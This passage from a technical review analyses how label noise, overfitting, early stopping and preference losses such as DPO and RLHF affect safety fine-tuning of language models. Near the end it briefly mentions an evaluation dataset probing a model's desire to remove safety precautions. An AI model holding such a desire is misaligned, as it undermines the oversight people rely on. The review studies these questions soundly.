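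Their experiments with image classifiers are consistent with this. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, widening the network improved its accuracy at the end of training. On ImageNet, where the network had about ten parameters per image, validation loss rose during long training. The next section compares such networks with their own earlier checkpoints.

Fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the 42,000 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF gives about 190,000 parameters per pair, far beyond this mild regime. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, can come much closer. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained about 628,000 parameters on IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews, or about 13 parameters per review. *Why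 LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) contains a proof that low-rank updates cannot produce some assignments of labels, so a small adapter may be unable to interpolate.

Low-dimensional inputs cause a different problem. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studies functions that pass through every noisy label while staying nearly as smooth as possible. When the dimension is fixed, each of n training points has a neighbourhood containing roughly 1/n of all inputs. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label cannot return to the correct value immediately, so it is also wrong in part of that neighbourhood. A constant fraction of the labels are substantially wrong, so the affected neighbourhoods together cover a constant share of inputs, no matter how large n becomes.

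Karhadkar and colleagues call any such lasting error harmful, so their result covers tempered overfitting. It applies to regression and requires inputs spread fairly evenly over a region of the input space. Text embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text, are probably much more clustered.

Even with enough dimensions, benign overfitting can fail if the true relationship isn't linear in the features. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, considers inputs with a few informative features and many others that are almost unrelated from one example to the next. Interpolation gives less weight to examples whose uninformative part is large, so an example counts a quarter as much if that part is twice as long. This weighting is harmless if one linear rule is correct everywhere, but if different types of prompt need different rules, the model learns the wrong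 compromise between them.

Shamir also gives a general reason why interpolation cannot suit every regression problem. Suppose three people rate nearly identical prompts 0, 0 and 90 for harm. The best single prediction is 30 under squared error and 0 under absolute error. A model that reproduces all three ratings has zero training loss under both measures, so nothing in its training determines whether it should predict 30 or 0 for the next similar prompt.

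Fitting noise is again harmless under broader conditions in classification than in regression. In the same setting, Shamir shows that fitting every label amounts to minimising a weighted squared hinge loss on the informative features. This loss penalises predictions with the wrong sign or too small a margin, so minimising it usually gives the right sign. If a linear rule separates the correct labels, fitting every label is benign for at least some positive noise rate under almost any distribution of the informative features.

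### Does fine-tuning meet the assumptions?

| Result | Main assumptions | Fit with safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign linear regression, Bartlett and colleagues | Correct linear model; smallest-norm fit; feature components independent after rotation and rescaling; Rₖ far above n and r₀ far below it | Partial at best; independence fails and the ranks are unknown |
| Benign classification, Muthukumar and colleagues | Gaussian features; linear rule; independent label flips; training to convergence | Poor on features and noise; many runs stop early |
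| Benign one-hidden-layer network, Frei and colleagues | Two separated clusters; d at least about n² log n; low noise rate; small random starting weights | Poor; pretrained models start elsewhere and prompts form many groups |
| Two-layer transformer, Zhang and colleagues | One signal token and one Gaussian noise token; at least n⁴ dimensions; random starting weights | Very poor |
| Benign classification, Shamir | A fixed number of informative features; remaining features nearly unrelated across examples; maximum-margin fit | Possible for varied prompts, doubtful for near-duplicates |
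| Tempered kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues | Fixed features; power-law eigenvalues; Gaussian components; random noise | Partial; some language-model features follow power laws |
| Persistent error in linear classification, Wen and colleagues | Two Gaussian clusters; fixed ratio of parameters to examples; random flips | Plausible ratio for small adapters, not for full fine-tuning |
| Persistent error in smooth regression, Karhadkar and colleagues | Fixed dimension; evenly spread inputs; nearly smoothest fit | Fixed dimension is plausible, even spread is not |

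The linear theory applies most directly if fine-tuning barely changes how the model works. The model's output is then roughly its original output plus a linear function of the weight changes. This function's features are gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would alter the output for a given input. Their inner products form the neural tangent kernel. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tests this approximation on 14 language tasks and finds, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note, that it holds only sometimes.

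Rahimi Afzal and colleagues make the linear approximation more accurate by penalising changes from the pretrained weights. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, a moderate penalty cut the divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linear version from 0.210 to 0.138, with almost no change in accuracy. So near-linear fine-tuning can work well, at least for a small model on a simple task. The drift penalty in RLHF instead penalises changes in output probabilities, which can stay similar even when the weights change a lot.

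Even if a linear model approximates a neural network well, Bartlett and colleagues' theorem still assumes independent features. They say that gradient features violate this assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) later replaced the theorem's condition on the inputs with a weaker one and still found that the effective ranks determine the outcome, so the ranks are worth knowing even where the original theorem fails.

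Pretraining can help by putting useful distinctions, such as that between medical and programming questions, into strong feature directions before fine-tuning on safety labels begins. But those features are imperfect. In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026), errors left over from pretraining act like extra noise during fine-tuning, so the model must absorb them as well as the errors in the labels.

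The assumption of independent errors, which most of these proofs share, is probably the hardest to satisfy. When errors share a topic, the side effects of fitting them no longer cancel. They push predictions on that topic in the same direction, and because the topic is a strong direction, the model has no reason to hide the errors in weak ones. The proof by Frei and colleagues allows patterned errors but requires a low noise rate, and published estimates for HH-RLHF start at about 25%. (Theory on strong models that learn from weak supervisors, covered later, deals with patterned errors more directly.)

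### What researchers have measured in language models

No published study appears to report rₖ or Rₖ for the gradient features of a language model fine-tuned on safety labels. One reason is the computation required. A full kernel for 42,000 examples has about 1.8 billion entries, each comparing two gradients with as many components as the model has trainable weights. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct calculation is limited to fairly small models and datasets. It introduces a measure of which eigenvalues are driving learning at a given point in training, which takes less computation but doesn't give the effective ranks. In small language models, this measure moved towards weaker directions during pretraining.

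Existing kernel measurements use very few examples. *RoCoFT* (2024) plots kernel eigenvalues for tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used 32 examples to compute kernels for RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, and found that the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. This result alone cannot show whether fitting noise would be harmless. It could mean that there are too few weak directions to absorb noise, but benign overfitting also requires small eigenvalues, as long as they are roughly equal. A 32-by-32 kernel also has at most 32 nonzero eigenvalues, so it cannot show whether thousands more directions exist.

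More data exist on hidden states, the vectors that a model computes as it reads text. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) reports a few very large eigenvalues and a heavy tail in BERT, an older language model, before fine-tuning. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found power-law spectra in several newer model families. These results broadly match the theory's requirement of a few strong directions followed by a long tail, but a power law that falls too steeply would make overfitting tempered.

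Li and colleagues also found that the effective rank of hidden states in an 8-billion-parameter model rose during both SFT and DPO. Their measure differs from Rₖ because it is based on entropy and counts all directions, including the strongest. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the participation ratio, which is the same as R₀, and proposes measuring refusals separately from other text. Neither measure gives the effective rank that remains after removing the strongest directions.

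The final hidden layer has too few dimensions for benign overfitting on a large dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 numbers in that layer, and Rₖ can't exceed the number of dimensions. Benign overfitting on 42,000 pairs would need an Rₖ well above 42,000. If developers froze the language model and trained only a linear reward score on its final layer, the score usually couldn't interpolate noisy labels. Any benign overfitting would have to come from training the deeper weights, where measurements are scarcest.

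The rise in effective rank during fine-tuning has two plausible interpretations. In the linear theory, more weak directions make it easier to fit errors harmlessly. Li and colleagues instead connect the rise with memorising training examples and performing worse on unfamiliar ones. They fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH data. Later checkpoints had lower loss on held-out HH examples, but their loss on a different instruction dataset did not improve in the same way. The experiment varied the amount of pretraining, not the label noise, so it cannot settle which interpretation is right.

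Another test by Li and colleagues suggests that a language model's weak directions hold knowledge the model uses. When they kept only the ten strongest directions in the hidden states of OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on science questions fell from 97% to about 16%. Removing only those ten left accuracy at almost 97%. The model's knowledge was spread across directions that a simple split into strong signal and weak noise would treat as unimportant. If a safety rule also depends on such directions, a small set of labels may not be enough to learn it, even if the same directions absorb random errors well.

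## Stopping early compared with training to the end

Even when overfitting is benign, an earlier checkpoint may be better than the final model. Suppose the final model's error is 10/√n for n training examples, and the best earlier checkpoint's error is 5/√n. Both errors approach zero as n grows, so the overfitting is benign, but stopping early halves the error at every dataset size. Feldman (2019) raises this point in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, objecting that proofs of harmless interpolation give no reason to fit every label, because some method that doesn't fit them all does at least as well on the problems the proofs cover.

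### Shared structure first, individual errors later

The usual argument for early stopping is that a network learns the correct answers before it fits the wrong labels. Suppose a dataset contains 100 nearly identical questions about force-quitting programs, and 25 of them have the wrong label. All 100 examples affect nearly the same weights, so the 25 wrong labels cancel out 25 of the correct ones, and the remaining 50 move the network towards the right answer. To fit the 25 mistakes, the network has to use small differences between the questions, which takes much longer.

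Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved an early version of this account for networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the inputs form tight clusters and that each cluster has one correct label. With labels of +1 and −1, even if up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster are wrong, the network soon learns to predict the correct label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The weights must move much further from their starting values to fit the wrong labels.

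Li and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits after replacing up to half of the labels with random ones. When they stopped training early, the network predicted the true labels of nearly all the training images. After 200 passes through the data, it had fitted the random labels and did worse on new digits.

The proof doesn't require the errors to be random, only that correct labels keep a large majority within each cluster. If labellers mark every question about ibuprofen for refusal, the mistake is a pattern the examples share, so the network learns it first and early stopping can't remove it.

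*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) follows networks to the end of training on noisy data in which the correct output depends on one hidden direction in the input. The network first finds this direction, and its training and test errors fall together. Training error then declines slowly for a long time while test error hardly changes. Eventually the output weights grow large enough to fit the noise, and test error rises until the network is no better than a method with fixed features. In effect, it has unlearned the hidden direction. Wider networks reach this last phase later if the training set grows in proportion to the width.

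Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, reach a similar conclusion for classification. Each of their inputs has one part that determines the correct label and another that is random. Early in training, a two-layer network predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and its error on new inputs is close to zero. Later, it fits some of the wrong labels, and its error on new inputs ends up at least half the fraction of labels flipped, so at least 10% when 20% are flipped.

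This lower bound depends on an unusual test set, in which every input reuses the random detail from a training example with fresh noise added. The details that the network has linked to wrong labels therefore reappear in the test. A comparable test of a language model would consist of lightly reworded training prompts, so the bound doesn't apply to entirely new prompts.

Developers also can't tell from the theory when to stop training, so Han and colleagues recommend the usual practice of choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. Random errors in the validation labels only make the best checkpoint harder to identify, but systematic errors can make a worse checkpoint score highest.

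### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that large, deep image classifiers can behave quite differently. They built a training set of 7,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, with 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles. They kept the correct labels on the cats and dogs but gave each automobile a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". The networks could learn to tell cats from dogs, but could only memorise the automobile labels. The researchers measured how many automobile labels each network fitted and tested it on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

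The experiments compared six kinds of model, from a network with fixed random features to residual networks with up to 28 layers, at roughly 1, 10 and 100 trainable parameters per image. In line with the usual account, the test error of the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks eventually rose as they fitted the automobile labels. The larger, deeper networks had their lowest test error after they had fitted every automobile label, and further training did little or no harm.

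One possible explanation is that automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network might store their labels without affecting how it classifies the animals. The test set also contained no automobiles. To check this, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová moved the random labels to 1,400 cats and dogs. About half of those labels were correct by chance, so only about 10% of the training set was wrong. With squared loss, the larger deep networks again did best after fitting all the random labels, although some then got visibly worse. With logistic loss and a more typical training recipe, their test error stayed close to its lowest level.

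The pattern also held when the researchers changed the optimiser, the batch size and the number of images, and when they raised the share of random labels to as much as 80%. A larger share of random labels still left fewer useful examples and raised the final error, and stopping early did not reverse that increase.

The two-layer network in the same experiments did deteriorate, which fits the theory for shallow networks. The results suggest that size and depth matter, but they don't explain why.

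### A model in which interpolation is optimal

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a simpler learner, which they could solve exactly, to show that the best stopping point can be interpolation. Its inputs have d dimensions, and the correct label is the sign of a hidden linear function. Coin tosses replace a share q of the training labels, so the noise rate ε is q/2.

The learner is a kernel method, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training input. The kernel h(s) converts the overlap s between two inputs into a similarity score. An input's overlap with itself is 1, while two unrelated inputs in many dimensions have an overlap near 0. Two quantities determine how training turns out:

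μ₁² = h′(0)

μ⋆² = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)

The quantity μ₁ measures how strongly small overlaps between different inputs affect the predictions. The learner needs these overlaps to find the hidden rule. A second quantity, μ⋆, measures the extra similarity that each training input has with itself. The learner can use it to fit a single label while barely changing its predictions for other inputs, much as linear regression can fit errors along weak directions.

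If μ⋆ is too small compared with μ₁, the learner has to distort its version of the rule to fit the random labels. If μ⋆ is too large, the learner stores even the correct labels as isolated facts and learns less of the rule from them. The balance is exactly right when

μ₁ = c μ⋆, with c = 1/√(π/(2(1 − q)²) − 1)

When 20% of labels are randomised, which makes 10% of all labels wrong, (1 − q)² is 0.64 and c = 1/√(π/(2 × 0.64) − 1) ≈ 0.83. Early stopping then helps if μ₁ is more than 0.83 times μ⋆. Otherwise, test error keeps falling until the learner has fitted every label.

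With 20% of labels randomised, the best linear function explains about 41% of the variance in the labels and leaves 59% unexplained. The ratio of these is 0.69, and its square root is 0.83, the value of c. So at the boundary, the kernel splits its strength between the rule and individual labels in the same proportion as the labels themselves. Much of the unexplained variance arises because a linear function can't reproduce the jump from −1 to +1. Even if every label were correct, it could explain only 64% of the variance.

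Boncoraglio and Zdeborová distinguish three regimes. In rule-dominated kernels, μ₁ is above the boundary, and in fact-dominated kernels it is below. The critical kernel lies exactly on it. For 20% randomised labels and 1.5 training examples per input dimension, their formulas give these errors:

| Kernel | μ₁/μ⋆ | Test error after fitting every label | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-dominated | 3 | 30.1% | Before interpolation |
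| Critical | 0.83 | 27.4% | At interpolation |
| Fact-dominated | 0.3 | 28.3% | At interpolation |

No kernel in the family has an error below 27.4% at any point in training. Stopping early can bring the rule-dominated kernel's error close to this figure, but not all the way down to it. A penalty on large weights can reach it if the penalty's strength is chosen well, but the learner then no longer fits the labels exactly. A learner that gains nothing from early stopping can still perform poorly, as the fact-dominated kernel does.

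These results also show that optimal interpolation and benign overfitting are different. If the number of examples per dimension stays at 1.5, the critical kernel's error remains 27.4% however large the problem becomes, so the overfitting isn't benign, even though no earlier checkpoint does better. In the example that opened this section, the overfitting was benign, but an earlier checkpoint did better at every size.

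The boundary depends on the noise but not on the amount of data. If 25% of the labels are wrong, as in the lower estimate for HH-RLHF, q is 50% and c falls to about 0.44. Training a kernel with μ₁ = 0.6μ⋆ should therefore run to the end when 10% of labels are wrong, but stop early when 25% are. The benefit of stopping early can be small. For a kernel with a ratio of about 0.73, it starts to help once more than 26% of the labels are random, and the plotted gains above that level are mostly a few tenths of a percentage point.

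Simulations with a full nonlinear kernel matched the predicted curves. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová applied such kernels to the photographs, only some of the kernels benefited from early stopping. It remains an open question whether deep networks learn features with a similar balance.

### Why refusal labels may behave differently

Both the kernel theory and the image experiments use random labels that are independent of one another. But safety labels often contain systematic errors, such as the mistaken refusals about ibuprofen, and neither stopping early nor training to the end would correct those errors.

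The kernel theory also assumes that the hidden rule is unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Pretraining probably breaks this assumption, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that a rule aligned with particular directions can move the boundary. Their networks also started from random weights and had to learn from 7,000 images what cats and dogs look like, whereas a language model already has features for recognising many harmful requests before fine-tuning. Experiments on networks trained from scratch can't show whether a language model would learn the correct rule within a few steps and gain little from further training, or whether its existing features would make individual mistakes easier to store.

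The kernel theory also requires squared loss, but reward models and DPO use logistic loss, which keeps falling as margins grow, even after the model has fitted every label. The image experiments with logistic loss suggest that training past that point needn't increase classification error, but they measured only accuracy. A reward model could keep the same accuracy and still become far too confident about a mislabelled pair, which would affect RLHF.

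The cat-versus-dog task has two common classes, and the test used equal numbers of each, but a safety dataset covers many kinds of request, some of which appear only once or twice. Average accuracy can stay flat during late training while the model improves on some rare requests and gets worse on others.

### Rare cases that look like mistakes

The random labels in these experiments contain no information about new inputs, so memorising them can't help. In real data, some labels that differ from those of similar prompts are correct. Suppose one prompt in a dataset of 1,000 asks for a fake recall notice for a pacemaker, and the labeller rightly marks it for refusal. The dataset also contains dozens of ordinary requests for product notices, all marked for compliance. A learner with no other information about these prompts can't distinguish this refusal from the mistaken refusal of "How do I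 kill a frozen process?", because each is a lone refusal among similar prompts marked for compliance.

Early stopping may keep a model from learning the correct refusal for fake medical notices as well as the labeling mistakes, because a network tends to fit both late in training. If these notices make up one in 1,000 future requests, a model that hasn't learned to refuse them will mishandle 0.1% of all requests, and every request it mishandles will be harmful.

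Feldman turns this argument into a theorem. The data consist of many types of example, and the learner doesn't know in advance how common each type is. A type that appears once among n examples might have a true frequency of about 1/n and so be worth learning, or it might be so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. The learner can't tell which from a single example, so if it avoids memorising the useless cases, it also misses the useful ones.

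The expected cost of leaving such an example unfitted is the average frequency of types that appear exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common type is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and leaving one unfitted adds about 0.47/n to the error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is around 15%.

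When labels can be wrong, the error added by not fitting an example is proportional to how much more likely the recorded label is than any alternative. For a refusal label with no other evidence about the right answer, this margin is 1 − 2ε, where ε is the noise rate, so it is 0.8 at 10% noise and 0.5 at 25%. The argument applies only to examples with few close relatives in the data. If 30 similar prompts all have the opposite label, the model can infer the right answer from them, and fitting the exception may do harm. Feldman's theorem therefore supports memorising isolated labels, including some wrong ones, but not every label in a noisy dataset.

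Pretraining weakens the argument for memorising many safety labels. A language model may already recognise a fake recall notice as dangerous, so it can handle a request for one without memorising the example. Memorisation matters more for refusals that depend on a detail of the developer's policy, because the model has no other way to learn that detail.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later looked for memorised examples in several image datasets. Some had wrong labels or were outliers, while others were correct but unusual. Removing the memorised examples from training reduced accuracy significantly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites language results as evidence for the theory, but warns that memorisation can hurt when the noise rate is high.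 It also says it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) explains how memorising one unusual example could help a network classify another. In the paper's model, each input contains a clear feature of its class and a second part that looks like random detail. Earlier theory assumed that this detail had the same distribution in every class, which made it useless for prediction. Xu and Chen let the distribution differ between classes, so memorised details carry some information about the class and help the network classify unusual inputs where they are especially prominent.

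For refusals, such details might be the odd phrasing or technical vocabulary that often appears in one kind of harmful request. The benefit depends on how many examples each class has and on how much the details resemble those of other examples in the same class, compared with those in other classes. Adding data to one class weakens the theorem's guarantee for unusual members of the others. A developer who adds thousands of harmless prompts might therefore make rare harmful ones harder to recognise, although a weaker guarantee doesn't mean that accuracy will fall.

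In Xu and Chen's theorem, the inputs are noisy but every label is correct, so the result supports memorising unusual but correct examples, not wrong labels. If a developer could have someone recheck the last few hundred labels a model fits, that would work better than stopping early or fitting them all, because the reviewer could separate the correct exceptions from the mistakes.

### Fresh noise at every step

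Some researchers add label noise to prevent memorisation. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) start with correct labels and flip a small, newly chosen random share of them at each training step. They study a two-layer network whose inputs contain a weak signal and a lot of random detail. Ordinary gradient descent fits all the training labels by memorising the detail, and its test error is at least 24%. With fresh flips at each step, the test error approaches zero when the inputs have enough dimensions.

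The flips work because they are temporary. Over 100 passes through the data, a labeller's mistake pushes the model in the wrong direction every time, while a correct label with a 10% chance of being flipped at each step pushes it in the right direction about 90 times. The flips also limit the model's confidence. At a 10% flip rate, the expected logistic loss for an example is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, so memorising the example more strongly does not lower the loss. Meanwhile, the signal shared by all the examples continues to grow.

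A model trained with fresh label flips never fits its training data exactly, and its training loss stays well above zero. Huang and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, and fresh label flips improved its accuracy most when the image noise was strongest. These results support regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. They are not evidence that fitting permanent labelling errors is useful.

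Reward models are commonly trained in a single pass through the data, which uses each label only once. A permanent error then has the same effect as a fresh flip. But the proof relies on flips averaging out over many passes through the same examples, so it gives no reason to expect labellers' mistakes to help in a single pass either.

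## What theory says about preference losses and flawed supervisors

A regression label gives the model a number to match, so fitting naturally ends when the model's output reaches that number. A preference label only indicates which response is preferred, so it determines the sign of the reward margin but not how large the margin should be.

If 80% of people would choose response A over response B, the best margin is about 1.4, but a model can learn that only from many labels for the same pair. Often the dataset contains just one, and there is a 20% chance that it marks B as preferred. Whichever response it marks, no finite margin minimises the loss.

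*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that this defeats DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. To reach a margin of z, the model must shift the log-probability of one response relative to the other by z/β, so a larger β normally means a smaller shift. But when all the labels for a pair agree, the optimal margin is infinite, so the optimal DPO model gives the losing response a probability of zero for any β. A few extra labels don't reliably prevent this, because three people drawn from the population above would all choose A 51% of the time.

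### Thirty nats for one wrong label

Real training stops before any margin becomes infinite, but it can still shift the model's probabilities by very large amounts. Lowering the DPO loss on one pair to about 0.05 requires a margin of 3. With β = 0.1, the model must then shift the relative log-probability of the two responses by 30 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies their odds by about ten trillion.

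Suppose a labeller marks a harmful reply as safer than a refusal, and the starting model is 1,000 times likelier to write the refusal. After a 30-nat shift, the model is about ten billion times likelier to write the harmful reply than the refusal. The change per token can be modest if the responses are long. Spread evenly over two 100-token responses, 30 nats is 0.15 nats per token, which changes each token's probability by about 16%. If the responses are single words, the whole shift falls on one or two tokens.

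With a β of 1, the same loss would require only 3 nats. So β limits how far the model shifts if training stops at a given loss, but not if training continues.

Two features of the logistic loss affect how quickly this happens. First, a pair's gradient is proportional to σ(−z), so it shrinks as the margin z grows. Under plain gradient descent, a pair trained alone takes about 20 times as many steps to reach a margin of 6 as to reach 3. Second, the gradient is largest for pairs that the model ranks against their labels. Once a model has learned the correct rule well enough to give typical pairs a margin of 2, a pair with a flipped label has a margin of −2, and its gradient is about seven times as large as that of a correctly labeled pair.

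The same arithmetic applies to RLHF, where a reward gap of 3 with β = 0.1 also produces a shift of 30 nats. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is safer in practice because developers underfit their reward models, which keeps the rewards small. A gap of 0.5 would shift the language model by only 5 nats. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, although developers can still stop its training early.

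The same researchers proposed IPO, which has a target margin of one half. At β = 0.1, that is also 5 nats, enough to multiply the odds by about 150. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise contrasts IPO's loss, which discourages large departures from the starting model's probability ratios, with DPO's, whose minimiser on a finite dataset can depart from them without limit. Noise-corrected versions of DPO, such as the one by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, adjust the logistic loss instead.

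### Rare comparisons and runaway rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a single comparison can ruin a reward model. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, a fully trained reward model scores it infinitely higher than the first, and RLHF then produces the worse response every time.

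By their theorem, for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the reward model has at least a 9% chance of an expected loss on new comparisons that exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. The 9% arises because the rare comparison appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets, and its label favours the worse response in 27% of those. A label that favours the better response also sends the margin to infinity. The reward model then chooses correctly, but its loss would be infinite if a single new labeller disagreed.

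This is consistent with the standard result that reward estimates converge to the truth as data grow. That result assumes that each comparison keeps a fixed frequency, so even rare ones eventually appear many times. In the theorem, the rare comparison gets rarer as the dataset grows, much like the one-off examples in Feldman's argument for memorisation. Feldman counts wrong decisions, and a lone label can help avoid one because it is some evidence about which response is better, but it does not justify learning an enormous margin.

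Zhu and colleagues also explain why a short training run works. If all rewards start out equal, one gradient step gives each response a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response scores about 460 and the third scores 1 or −1, so the lone label can't change which response comes first. However, this rule is biased towards responses that labellers compared often. A response that won 60 of 100 comparisons would score 20, ahead of one that won all 10 of its own.

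Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each pass, the algorithm replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. For a pair with many comparisons, the rewards change faster than the labels, and the model's prediction approaches the observed preference rate. For a pair with few comparisons, the label moves towards one half before the model learns a large reward gap. The result still depends on the step sizes and on when training stops. In the simplified equations the paper analyses, the only stable end point is a reward gap of zero, so training for long enough would erase well-supported preferences too.

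They tested the method on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF, with new labels sampled from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the loss of the smoothed versions kept falling. In RLHF, training against the ordinary reward models eventually lowered the true reward, but training against the smoothed ones kept raising it.

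These simulated labels contained only random errors. If labellers repeatedly make the same mistake about medication, smoothing keeps the mistake as if it were a well-supported preference. Smoothing also moves a correct label on a rare prompt, such as the request for a fake pacemaker recall, towards indifference, just as it would a wrong one.

### Preferences that no score can express

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid infinite margins by assuming no preference is certain. They prove their finite-sample bounds for models whose scores stay within a fixed range. Their main result concerns a different error, which remains even with unlimited data and model capacity.

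DPO and reward models give each response a single score, so the margins between responses must add up. If people prefer A to B and B to C 80% of the time, each margin is about 1.4, and the margin between A and C must be about 2.8, which corresponds to 94%. If people actually prefer A to C only 80% of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. When each pair is equally common, the best scores predict about 73% for the first two pairs and 87% for A over C. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by adding the true margins from A to B, B to C and C back to A for each set of three responses. The sum is zero whenever scores can express the preferences.

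Wrong labels can also create cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No score can rank all three pairs as labelled, so interpolation is impossible. If each of the three labels has an independent 25% chance of being wrong, a cycle appears in about 19% of such triples. Datasets with only one pair per prompt avoid the problem because a cycle requires at least three pairs.

Wills and colleagues also show that the shortfall in ranking accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 means a shortfall of at most 20 percentage points. A large excess loss does not imply poor ranking, however, because a few confident mistakes can make the average loss very large while the model ranks almost every pair correctly. A rising held-out loss therefore does not by itself show that fitting noisy labels has damaged a model's choices.

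### A guarantee for the first steps of training

Im and Li prove a bound on ranking errors that covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. They analyse random flips and a second noise model, in which a label is correct with probability σ(gap/ω). The gap is the true difference in reward, and ω sets the labellers' uncertainty. With ω = 1, labellers get 12% of pairs wrong when the gap is 2, and 45% when it is 0.2. With ω = 2, they get 27% wrong when the gap is 2.

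The proof assumes that each prompt's final-layer embedding belongs to one of two clusters on a sphere. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a bell curve, and a parameter γ measures how tightly the cluster concentrates around its centre. Every prompt has the same two possible one-token answers, one correct throughout the first cluster and the other throughout the second. This setup is closer to a yes-or-no decision about refusing than to a comparison of two long replies.

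With N examples in d dimensions, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the error on new prompts is at most

c exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c, provided that ε is no higher than ½ minus a term proportional to ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N/N). The noise rate doesn't appear in the bound itself. Below the threshold, the guarantee is as strong for noisy labels as for clean ones, but noisier labels require more data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the required sample size grows at least as

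1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²)

Training with a noise rate of 25% requires 4 times as many examples as training with clean labels. The factor is about 21 at 38.97%, the higher estimate for HH-RLHF, and 100 at 45%. When γ is small, halving it also quadruples the number of examples required.

The squared factor comes from the first update. At the start, every margin is zero and every pair has equal weight, so the update follows the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Random flips shrink this difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε but don't change its direction on average. Sampling error can change the direction, but it falls as 1/√N, so the model needs enough examples to make the error small relative to the shrunken difference.

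The rest of the proof shows that the decision boundary hardly turns during a short period after the first update. For DPO, the theorem's conditions keep this period so short that no margin can grow beyond about 0.01, and the average loss can fall only from 0.693 to about 0.688. At that stage the model gives the right answer even for most flipped training examples, so with 25% noise it matches only about 75% of its training labels. The theorem therefore covers only training that stops very early, before the model interpolates the noisy labels.

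Taken literally, its conditions also exclude practically every real dataset. They require the cluster centres to be more than 156° apart, which they allow only if the dataset has more than 26 billion examples. Constants in such proofs are often much too pessimistic, so the experiments are a better guide to whether the predicted pattern holds.

### Two behaviours in Llama

Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's behaviour datasets, which have short answers and fairly clean labels. One concerns a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other concerns willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate. The model's embeddings separated the two answers poorly for the first behaviour, with a distance of 5.1 between the average embeddings, and well for the second, with a distance of 18.3.

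The researchers flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, trained for two passes with β = 0.1, and averaged ten runs. As the theory predicts, accuracy on the well-separated behaviour did not fall much until the noise rate was fairly high, while accuracy on the safety behaviour began to fall almost linearly at a much lower rate of noise. The pattern was the same for all three losses and under the second noise model.

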